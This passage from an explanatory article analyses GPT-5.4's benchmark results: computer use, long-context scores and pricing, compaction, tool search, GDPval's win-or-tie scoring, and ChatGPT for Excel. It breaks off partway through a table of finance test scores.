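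Xie and colleagues also tested their students on 100 tasks from the original WebArena, and the students completed 88%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 67.3%, because the tasks were a sample from an earlier version of the benchmark. Still, it doesn't support the idea that GPT-5.4 had passed people at using a computer in general.

On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using only screenshots. OpenAI compared this with 70.9% for the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The Atlas score comes from a finished product, not from GPT-5.2 in the same setup, so the 22-point difference may include changes in the software around the model.

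The most practical evidence came from a customer quoted in OpenAI's launch post. The customer tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. It reported that the model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and within three attempts every time, compared with roughly 73% to 79% for earlier computer-use models. It also said that sessions were about three times faster and used about 70% fewer tokens.

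This was a real job at a much larger scale than OSWorld, but the evidence is a customer testimonial in OpenAI's own announcement. The quotation doesn't specify the earlier models or how the customer checked success. At one session per website, a 95% success rate would still leave about 1,500 failures after the first round. Retrying fixes them only if the customer's software can detect which sessions failed and if a failed attempt does no harm. Looking up a tax bill again is harmless, but retrying a payment could pay the same bill twice.

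### The best scores since

Other models soon passed GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified. On April 20, 2026, less than seven weeks after GPT-5.4's release, H Company's specialized model Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two runs. By August 7, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model working without a framework, at 86.0%, and the framework Intelligence-Indeed Agent led the full list at 90.2%. If Epoch AI's estimate of invalid tasks still holds, the benchmark can't measure much improvement beyond that score.

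XLANG Lab had released a harder benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, on June 26. The paper *OSWorld2.0* (2026) describes 108 long workflows, each a realistic job from beginning to end. According to Epoch AI, a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, roughly fifty times the students' median on the original OSWorld tasks.

OSWorld 2.0 has a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint a model satisfies, and a strict score, which counts only tasks in which the model satisfies every checkpoint. A model that satisfies nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints in a task gets a partial score of 90% for that task and a strict score of zero.

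The highest result on Steel.dev, which tracks scores for AI agents, is a partial score of 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its strict score was 41.7%, so it left more than half of the tasks incomplete. Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading, which makes the result hard to compare with others. Simular's newer agent, Sai, had a partial score of 73.0% and a strict score of 28.25%, and cost $15.70 per task.

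OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that don't need the internet. In a simulation of its working speed, Astra took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

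## How well does GPT-5.4 use its one-million-token context window?

GPT-5.4 handles inputs up to about a quarter of its maximum length well, but it handles the longest ones poorly. In OpenAI's own tests, it could usually find the right passage in up to 256,000 tokens of text, but its scores fell steeply on longer inputs. Prompts above 272,000 tokens also cost twice as much per input token. Most developers therefore had good reasons to keep prompts shorter, and two features, compaction and tool search, helped them do so.

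### Where the large window applied

The API's context window holds 1,050,000 tokens, which leaves 922,000 for input if a request reserves room for the longest possible output. GPT-5.4 Pro had the same window, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists a 400,000-token window for the smaller model.

In Codex, the standard window was 272,000 tokens. Users could try the one-million-token window by changing two settings, the window size and the point at which Codex compacts the session. OpenAI counted requests above 272,000 tokens against a subscriber's allowance at double the normal rate. ChatGPT didn't offer the larger window.

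GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first reasoning model with a one-million-token context window. GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, released almost eleven months earlier, on April 14, 2025, also accepted up to a million tokens, but GPT-4.1 didn't produce a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's statement to developers that the window "was introduced with GPT-5.4" is therefore true only of its reasoning models.

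### Two tests of long inputs

The simplest test of a long context is a "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4.1 could already find the needle anywhere in a million tokens. OpenAI released two harder tests with that model and later used them to test GPT-5.4.

One test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), which OpenAI adapted from one by Google. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs, a story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. In the eight-needle version, the user makes one of these requests eight times and gets a different text each time. At the end, the user asks for, say, the third poem about tapirs. The model has to count the tapir poems, ignore the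 similar texts around them and copy out the third.

Mai and Attia (2025) explain in *HELM Long Context* that an MRCR answer must begin with a random string of characters given in the question. An answer without the string scores zero. Otherwise, a program measures how closely the answer matches the correct text, so a model that copies the wrong tapir poem can still earn some credit for the text the two poems share. The scores are therefore not simple percentages of correct answers. If OpenAI graded the second version of MRCR, which it used for GPT-5.4, in the same way, the model probably found the right text less often than its scores imply.

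The other test, Graphwalks, fills the context with a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links. The real test uses random strings as names for the points, but suppose a small graph has the links C → E, B → D, A → C, C → D, A → B, listed in that order. A breadth-first search (BFS) question asks which points are a certain number of steps from a starting point. For two steps from A, the model has to find the links from A to B and C, and then the links from those points to D and E. Two of the links it needs, C → E and B → D, come before any mention of A, so reading the list once from start to finish isn't enough. A "parents" question asks which points link directly to a given point. For D, the answer is B and C.

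### How the scores fell

OpenAI published these results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, where K means a thousand tokens:

| Test | Input length | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 8 needles | 4K–8K | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| | 8K–16K | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| | 16K–32K | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| | 32K–64K | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| | 64K–128K | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| | 128K–256K | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| | 256K–512K | – | 57.5% |
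| | 512K–1M | – | 36.6% |
| Graphwalks BFS | Up to 128K | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| | 256K–1M | – | 21.4% |
| Graphwalks parents | Up to 128K | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| | 256K–1M | – | 32.4% |

GPT-5.4 accepts much longer inputs than GPT-5.2, but it scored an average of only 0.7 points higher on the six MRCR length ranges where both were tested.

The fall is even steeper on Graphwalks. OpenAI gave no Graphwalks result for inputs between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, so it isn't clear whether the score drops gradually or suddenly.

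GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on BFS questions up to 128,000 tokens and 19.0% on longer ones. Eleven months later, GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher on the shorter graphs but only about two points higher on the longer ones, even though it is a much stronger model and uses a chain of thought. This comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-5.4, because its longer range starts at 256,000 tokens and GPT-4.1's at 128,000. The Decoder noted that GPT-4.1's MRCR results also fell with length, from 80% to around 50% at the full window.

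OpenAI published long-context scores only for the xhigh reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4 would probably do worse at lower settings.

### Loading a whole codebase

Some codebases fit in the part of the window that GPT-5.4 uses well. OpenAI said that a million tokens could hold more than eight copies of React's code, a popular library for building web interfaces. One copy is therefore less than 125,000 tokens, a length at which GPT-5.4 scored 86% or more on MRCR.

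These weaknesses matter for a large codebase, which might take up 800,000 tokens. Large codebases contain many near-copies, such as eight functions called "save" in different folders, or an old and a new version of the same form. Asking GPT-5.4 to change one of them is a bit like asking for the third tapir poem. Asking what else the change will break is closer to Graphwalks, because the model has to follow calls from one file to another. OpenAI compared Graphwalks to jumping between files when writing code.

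Real code is easier in one respect. The names in Graphwalks are meaningless, whereas a function called "save_invoice" in a folder called "billing" gives the model a lot of help. The kind of question also makes a large difference, as Mai and Attia found when they tested models from five developers at Stanford in September 2025. They used inputs of up to about 128,000 words and 100 examples per task. GPT-4.1, which had the best average, got these scores:

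| Task | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel | 97% |
| Questions with the answer in one passage | 88% |
| Questions that require combining passages | 70% |
| MRCR | 21% |

In these tests, which came before GPT-5.4, the highest MRCR score of any model was 26%. The models may have already known some of the novels, although the main characters' names had been replaced. But the same model did very well on one long-context task and very badly on another, so GPT-5.4's 36.6% on MRCR doesn't mean that it would get most questions about a long document wrong. It might describe the overall structure of an 800,000-token codebase quite well and still edit the wrong "save" function.

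For precise changes, it is safer to let the model search the project and open only the files it needs, as an agent in Codex can. A developer without an agent could make one long request to identify the relevant files, check the list, and then send only those files in a second request.

### The surcharge above 272,000 tokens

For prompts with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the normal input price and 1.5 times the normal output price. The higher prices apply to the whole prompt, not just to the tokens above the limit. At the standard prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, two requests with the same length of answer cost:

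| Input tokens | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5,000 | $0.50 | $0.075 | $0.58 |
| 800,000 | 5,000 | $4.00 | $0.113 | $4.11 |

Four times as much input costs about seven times as much. If the developer can split the material into four requests, each with a 5,000-token answer, the total is $2.30. The price also jumps when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. A request at that limit with a 5,000-token answer costs about $0.76, and one more input token raises it to $1.47.

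OpenAI seems to bill each request by its own length, since its developer guide refers to separate prices for requests under and over the limit. But it also says the higher prices apply "for the full session", which could mean that later, shorter requests in the same session cost more too.

GPT-4.1 had no such surcharge, so the 800,000-token request would have cost $1.64 at its launch prices. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose 272,000 for GPT-5.4, but a 400,000-token window has 272,000 tokens left after subtracting 128,000 for output. Developers using GPT-5.4 therefore started paying extra at about the longest input GPT-5.4 mini can accept.

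### Compaction

Long sessions get expensive because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent has read forty files, it processes their contents again even when it is only fixing a spelling mistake. Compaction replaces much of this history with a condensed version.

The developer sets a limit, for example 200,000 tokens. When the conversation passes that limit, OpenAI's server produces a "compaction item", which holds important information and reasoning from earlier in the conversation in fewer tokens. The server then removes older material and the model continues. The item is encrypted, so the developer can't read it. Developers can also request compaction at a convenient point, such as the end of a subtask.

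OpenAI introduced compaction on request with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and added an automatic version in February 2026. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first mainline model trained to work with compaction.

Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report* (2026) describes a test by a company developing an AI shopping assistant. At each turn, the testers sent GPT-5.4 a long extract from *Moby-Dick* and asked for a summary of everything so far. With the limit at 200,000 tokens, the model completed all 20 turns and the server compacted the conversation five times. The first compaction reduced the input from about 225,000 tokens to 159,000 at the next turn. Turns with compaction averaged around 30 seconds, and the others about 8 seconds.

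Without compaction, GPT-5 mini failed at turn 13, after reaching 263,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 has a much larger window and could have continued past that point without compaction, so the comparison shows only that compaction keeps a conversation below a chosen length.

The test also provides little evidence of how much the model forgot. Fetch Rewards saw no loss of quality, but it didn't measure this and recommended a separate test of whether details such as a shopper's preferences survived. Its code seems to have sent the full conversation at every turn while also linking to the copy stored by OpenAI. OpenAI tells developers who use the link to send only the new message. Much of the text was probably duplicated as a result, and duplicates are easy to condense without losing information.

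Compaction can even raise the cost in the short term. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the API can reuse its work on those "cached" tokens and charge a tenth of the normal input price for them, but compaction changes the beginning of the prompt. In the Fetch Rewards test, most of the 225,000 tokens before the first compaction were cached, so at standard prices the input for that turn cost about $0.14. None of the 159,000 tokens at the next turn were cached, and they cost about $0.40. The developer saves money only if the shorter conversation continues for long enough, and in this test the server compacted it again every second turn.

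### Tool search

Tool definitions can also fill up a prompt. Each one gives the model a tool's name, purpose and required inputs. Developers often connect tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, programs that offer groups of tools in a standard format. Before tool search, the API put every definition into the prompt at the start, which could add tens of thousands of tokens to each request.

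With tool search, the model starts with a short list and loads a tool's full definition only when it needs it. OpenAI's *Tool search* gives the example of a group of tools called "crm", for looking up customers and managing orders. When a user asks which orders a customer still has open, the model has only the group's name and description. These suggest that the group is relevant, so the model requests a search. The API then adds the definition of a tool called "list_open_orders", which requires a customer ID, and the model calls it. The API adds the definition at the end of the context, so the beginning stays the same and the cached price still applies to it.

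Developers can let OpenAI run the search or run it in their own software, for example when different customers have access to different tools. OpenAI recommends putting tools in groups of fewer than ten with clear descriptions. If a developer defers a single tool without a group, the model still receives its name and description at the start, so deferring it saves less. A vague group description might make the model overlook a tool it needs.

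OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use from the company Scale. It ran the tasks once with every tool definition in the prompt and once with tool search. Tool search reduced total tokens by 47% with the same accuracy.

OpenAI connected all 36 of the benchmark's servers for every task, which favored tool search. According to *MCP-Atlas* (2026), those servers offer 220 tools, and most tasks need only a few of the servers. The file server, for instance, is necessary in just 133 of the 1,000 tasks. An agent with five tools that it constantly uses would save very few tokens. But the result is good evidence for agents with hundreds of tools, where the main worry would be that the model fails to find the right one. On MCP Atlas as a whole, GPT-5.4 scored 67.2%, compared with 60.6% for GPT-5.2.

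### Long jobs with many tools

OpenAI also reported a score of 54.6% on Toolathlon, which tests longer tasks. In one task, an agent must read emails, extract students' assignments from the attachments, upload and grade them, and enter the results in a spreadsheet. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 108 tasks across 32 applications, often with vague instructions like those of real users. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 27 rounds of tool calls per task. The results of those calls accumulate in the context, and the paper reports that handling long contexts was a major problem for all the models tested.

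The best of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 38.6% in October 2025, so GPT-5.4's result was a large improvement in five months, though it still failed almost half of the tasks. The gain over OpenAI's own recent models was smaller. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 51.9%, a difference of about three tasks. OpenAI gave two scores for GPT-5.2 in the same announcement, 46.3% and 45.7%, without explaining why. GPT-5.4 also needed fewer rounds of tool calls than GPT-5.2, which matters for speed because the model has to wait for results after each round.

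### Long prompts since GPT-5.4

GPT-5.5 also had a one-million-token window. OpenAI has kept the 272,000-token threshold for higher prices in its newer models. Its September 2026 prices for the GPT-6 models include the same surcharge as GPT-5.4, with input above the threshold billed at double the normal rate and output at 1.5 times. At these prices, the request with 800,000 input tokens and a 5,000-token answer costs about $0.16 with GPT-6 Luna, $3.28 with GPT-6 Sol and $16.38 with GPT-6 Astra.

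Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI's Agents API, a service that runs agents for developers, has compacted conversations in the background by default to avoid the pause that compaction causes. OpenAI warns that this may use more tokens.

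## What does the 83% score on GDPval mean?

On GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same task. GPT-5.4's score means that in 83.0% of the comparisons, the expert judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 is better than 83% of professionals, or that it could do 83% of anyone's job. The score is good evidence that the model can produce documents, spreadsheets and slides to a professional standard when someone gives it complete instructions and all the files it needs, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do the rest of office work.

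### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the benchmark in *GDPval* (2025). It is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because they began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information.

In each sector, OpenAI looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. It had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work. The list has only four retail occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45. It includes lawyers, software developers and financial managers, but also concierges, order clerks and registered nurses.

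People from these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about a tenth of the applicants, who came mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The writers produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of these, five per occupation, and used them for the scores in the original study. Half of the 220 would take an expert five hours or less, and the longest would take 100 hours.

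### A task for a concierge

A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues includes one complete task, in which the model has to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership, called the hale club, that lets new or prospective members stay on the property before or while buying or building a home there. The concierges manage these reservations, and the model has to write the official instructions for entering a reservation.

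The model receives two Word documents, one with the steps for making a reservation and one with screenshots of the software. It has to turn them into a PDF that covers every step, tool and system, and uses the screenshots as a guide. The PDF should be easy to follow, have professional branding, and work in print and on a screen.

The professional who wrote the task also made a PDF. A grader with experience in the same occupation receives the request, the two Word documents and both PDFs, without being told which PDF came from the model. The grader picks the better PDF or rates them equally good, and explains the choice in writing. In the original study, each comparison took more than an hour on average.

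OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the writing, so the graders could sometimes have guessed the source. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Wins, ties and losses

Suppose graders make ten comparisons. They prefer the model's work in four, call three equal, and prefer the professional's work in three. The model's win-or-tie rate is (4 + 3) ÷ 10 = 70%. Seven wins and no ties would give the same score.

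OpenAI's 83.0% combines wins and ties, so GPT-5.4 lost 17.0% of the comparisons, but its win rate can't be determined from the score alone. If 20% were ties, for example, the model won 63%, and the professionals matched or beat it in the other 37%. GPT-5.4 won more often than it lost unless ties made up at least 66% of the comparisons, which seems unlikely.

Because ties count toward the score, two equally good workers who sometimes tie would each score above 50%. If they tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the time and score 60%.

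The 83% score counts ties as wins and gives every win the same weight, however narrow, so it doesn't measure how far GPT-5.4 outperformed professionals. Some headlines got this wrong, including ZDNET's, which Best Practice AI's *Expert Q&A* lists as saying that GPT-5.4 "clobbers humans on pro-level work in tests - by 83%". The score also isn't the share of professionals the model beat, because each task has one professional's version and the test doesn't rank those professionals against one another.

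Individual expert judgments are also fairly noisy. Two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, on a scale that gave partial credit when one of them chose a tie. The original study reduced this noise by having each model attempt every task three times and giving each attempt to three graders, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. OpenAI published the GPT-5.4 result without the number of comparisons or a margin of error.

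### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI reported these scores at the launch:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.9% |

The improvement on GDPval came with GPT-5.4, not with GPT-5.3-Codex as on OSWorld-Verified. In the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 isn't perfectly even, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a ChatGPT setting it described as slightly lower. The difference in effort probably explains only a small part of the 12-point gap. When Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort, more effort added at most 6.1 points.

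GPT-5.4 Pro scored one point lower than GPT-5.4. One point on 220 tasks is about two tasks, so the two models performed about equally well. An article by the education company DeepLearning.AI on how the two models compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro attributes the 83% to Pro, but that is the standard model's score. On this evidence, people who mainly want ordinary office documents have no reason to pay for Pro.

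### How much depends on appearance?

Graders judge style and layout as well as content, so some of the progress on GDPval may have come from tidier files. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it a longer prompt with instructions to convert its files to images and inspect every page. The black squares disappeared, the share of bad PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five points, even though the prompt didn't add to its knowledge of law or accounting.

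Results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time with PowerPoint files and 46% with PDFs, but only 14% with plain text. GPT-5 won 22% with plain text. Graders may have preferred attractive formatting. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations. Those tasks may have been harder for the models.

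OpenAI's other evidence about documents is about their appearance. Human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time, which OpenAI attributed to better aesthetics, more visual variety and more effective use of image generation. It didn't say how many prompts or raters it used. The comparison was only between two models, so it doesn't show whether a professional would have made better slides. It also doesn't show whether the numbers on the slides were right.

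### Can OpenAI grade its own model fairly?

OpenAI designed GDPval, ran it, and used the result to sell GPT-5.4. DeepLearning.AI noted that GPT-5.4 ranked highest, "as you would expect", on benchmarks that OpenAI developed.

One reply is that Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's model, beat every OpenAI model in the first published results. OpenAI also published 220 tasks with their reference files, so other organizations can run them.

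Publishing the tasks also creates a risk that later models will learn them during training. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have picked them up from the web by accident, because OpenAI published them on September 25, 2025, almost a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. But OpenAI could also train a model deliberately for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that extra training had improved an experimental version of GPT-5 on GDPval. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did something similar for GPT-5.4. If it did, the model may well have become more useful for office work, but its score would overstate its ability at work unlike GDPval's tasks.

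### What the tasks leave out

The golf club task gives the model everything it needs. A real concierge might first have to find out how the reservation system works, ask colleagues where mistakes happen, and revise the instructions after someone complains. In GDPval, the model gets one complete request and submits one finished answer. GDPval doesn't cover tasks that require personal data, a company's own software, conversations with other people, or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

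The graders rated about 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. But GPT-5 scored lower when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data or how to approach the problem. It had particular trouble working out the context. They haven't published the same experiment for GPT-5.4.

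Most jobs also involve more than tasks that can be written down, as OpenAI acknowledged. GDPval includes registered nurses, for example, but tests only the part of nursing that can be done at a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues warned against using the results to justify decisions about hiring, firing or pay.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *GDPx*, object instead to GDPval's choice of occupations. They call it a mistake to build a benchmark around shares of GDP, because they expect most early AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are especially valuable. Their test covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026. GDPval is still more useful for judging whether AI can help in an ordinary office, but the 12%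 score shows that other professional work can be much harder for AI.

### Rare but serious mistakes

A preference vote counts every loss equally, so a report that loses because of an ugly chart lowers the model's score as much as one that loses because it recommends fraud.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They rated about 3% of it "catastrophic", meaning it would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They rated about 26% "bad", meaning unfit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the second expert thought the model had done better than the professional.

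If 3% of GPT-5.4's losses were also catastrophic, about 0.5% of all its work would be, or one deliverable in 200. This is a rough guess, since nobody has published such ratings for GPT-5.4. It could be too low, because a grader may miss a dangerous error in a polished document and vote for that document. Professionals make serious mistakes too, but the study didn't measure how often, so it doesn't show whether the model is more dangerous than the person it would replace.

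### How much time could it save?

Someone still has to check the work, and this greatly reduces the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need alone. The averages for H and R were 404 and 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39.0%:

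4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 therefore saved only about 11% of the expert's time. If GPT-5.4 worked at the same speed and 83% of its results were good enough, the total time would be about 182 minutes, a saving of 55%. The expert would spend more than half of those 182 minutes reviewing the results.

These savings are much smaller than those implied by OpenAI's 2025 claim that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. OpenAI acknowledged that this figure covered only the time the model was running. But the savings formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

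### Tests by other companies

Two of the outside results came from customers OpenAI quoted in its launch announcement. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test AI models, said GPT-5.4 ranked first on APEX-Agents, its benchmark of professional services work. It praised the model's slide decks, financial models and legal analysis, and said it was faster and cheaper than its competitors. The quotation doesn't include a score, and a model can lead a difficult benchmark while failing most of the tasks.

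Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, reported that GPT-5.4 scored 91% on its BigLaw Bench. It said the model was better than others at structuring complex analysis of transactions and staying accurate across long contracts. The quotation doesn't include the scoring method, so the 91% isn't comparable with the 83% on GDPval. GPT-5.5 later scored 91.7%, according to AI News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 for autonomous enterprise AI work*, so the two models score almost the same on this benchmark.

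The most independent check is GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses OpenAI's 220 published tasks but compares models with one another. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that in the first version, each model had a command line and web access, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the better of two outputs. Artificial Analysis then converted the results into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

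GPT-5.4 did less well there. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* gives ratings of 1674 for GPT-5.4 and 1753 for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later. By the usual Elo formula, a 79-point gap means Claude's work would win about 61% of direct comparisons. In OpenAI's version of the test, GPT-5.4 led 83.0% to 80.3%.

The disagreement may come from the judges, the tools or the method. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but it used human experts, who are probably better judges than Gemini. They may not be much better, since OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Neither result shows a clear lead for GPT-5.4 over Claude Opus 4.7.

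Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges and a scale that fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so new ratings cannot be compared with GPT-5.4's 1674.

### Newer scores and workplace results

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), published in April, lists these GDPval scores for newer or competing models:

| Model | Wins or ties |
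|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored less than two points higher than GPT-5.4 on GDPval, and its Pro version again scored below the standard one. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis has added AA-Briefcase, a private test of longer business tasks.

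The available workplace evidence comes from OpenAI and its customers, and mostly concerns later models. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI said its finance team had used Codex to review 24,771 K-1 tax forms, which report people's shares of a business's income, and had finished two weeks faster than the year before. It also said one employee saved five to ten hours a week by automating a weekly business report. These are real jobs, but OpenAI chose the examples and didn't report error rates.

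Customers have run similar tests on GPT-6 Astra. In a test by Basis, which builds AI agents for accountants, Astra completed a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took, according to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra met 97.9% of the requirements for presentations in Hebbia's tests, 14.4 percentage points more than the best alternative. Both companies compared Astra with other models, not with accountants or analysts.

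## What is ChatGPT for Excel, and how good is GPT-5.4 at financial work?

ChatGPT for Excel is an add-in that puts ChatGPT in a panel beside a spreadsheet, where it can read the workbook and edit the cells. OpenAI released it in beta on the same day as GPT-5.4, the model it ran on. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.4 was far better than earlier models at building the spreadsheets that junior bankers make. But it was no better than GPT-5.2 at answering questions about company filings, and bankers in a separate study rated none of its work as ready to send to a client.

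### What the add-in does

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), ChatGPT could build a budget or forecast with live Excel formulas from a description in ordinary language. It could also follow formulas across sheets, explain why a result had changed and trace errors. This is most useful to someone who has taken over a colleague's large workbook.

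ChatGPT writes formulas that Excel then calculates. It prompts the user for permission before changing the workbook, and it links its explanations to the cells it used or edited. The user can review and undo each step. Excel had supported undo for other companies' add-ins only since September 2025, when Microsoft announced the feature in *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins* (2025).

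OpenAI warned that the beta could be slow and that users might have to tidy the formatting and work on complex formulas by hand. Its help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, adds that macros (small programs stored in a workbook) may not be fully supported. It recommends duplicating an important file before letting ChatGPT edit it.

OpenAI's announcement lists the beta as available worldwide to business and education customers, and to Plus and Pro subscribers outside the EU. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning* reported a launch only in the United States, Canada and Australia. OpenAI has updated its announcement since March, so the wider access may have come slightly later.

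### Changing one assumption

This example is invented, but it uses only functions that OpenAI describes. An analyst has a workbook that values a company by its future cash. The company should generate $100 million next year, $110 million the year after and $120 million in the third year, with the amount growing by 2% a year after that. It owes $300 million and has 50 million shares. The workbook uses a discount rate of 8%, which means $108 million in a year is worth $100 million today.

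The analyst asks ChatGPT to raise the discount rate to 9% on the "Inputs" sheet, leave the formatting alone, and list what changed. ChatGPT finds the cell, asks for permission and replaces one number. Excel then recalculates everything that depends on it:

| | At 8% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of the first three years' cash | $282.2 million | $277.0 million |
| Value today of all later cash | $1,619.4 million | $1,350.2 million |
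| Debt | −$300.0 million | −$300.0 million |
| Value of all shares | $1,601.6 million | $1,327.2 million |
| Value per share | $32.03 | $26.54 |

A one-point change cuts the value per share by 17%. Almost all of the fall comes from the later cash in the second row. The workbook calculates this by dividing the fourth year's cash, $122.4 million, by the discount rate minus the growth rate, and discounting the result back to today. The divisor rises from 6% to 7%, so the result shrinks a lot. ChatGPT should be able to explain this and link to the cells involved.

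Suppose a previous analyst typed "0.08" into that formula instead of linking it to the Inputs sheet. The divisor would stay at 6%, and the workbook would show $31.04 per share, which is $4.50 too high, with no visible sign of an error. The analyst could catch this by opening the linked cells, or by setting the rate to an extreme value such as 20% and checking that every row changes as it should.

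### Data services and controls

OpenAI also connected ChatGPT to services that sell financial data and news. The connections released that day included Moody's, Dow Jones Factiva, MSCI, Third Bridge and MT Newswires. The announcement also names S&P Global, LSEG and Daloopa. At the top, it lists FactSet among the additions, but further down it describes FactSet as "coming soon".

At launch, these connections worked in ChatGPT but not in the Excel add-in. An analyst could have ChatGPT gather figures with citations for a credit memo, but had to bring them into the workbook separately. Firms could also connect their own data through MCP servers. Access to a data source can depend on what the user or firm is entitled to see, so a connection doesn't necessarily replace a subscription.

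For regulated firms, OpenAI mostly pointed to the existing controls in ChatGPT Enterprise. The add-in is off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and administrators can decide which employees may use it. They can also keep audit logs, manage encryption keys and choose the region where OpenAI stores data. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on Enterprise data.

OpenAI warns that Microsoft's marketplace terms may allow Microsoft to read the add-in user's workbook, attachments and prompts. OpenAI may also keep some logs for 30 days for safety. A bank working on a confidential merger would need to be comfortable with both.

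### Three tests, three different results

OpenAI published three finance-related scores at the launch:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-banking spreadsheets (OpenAI's internal test) | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
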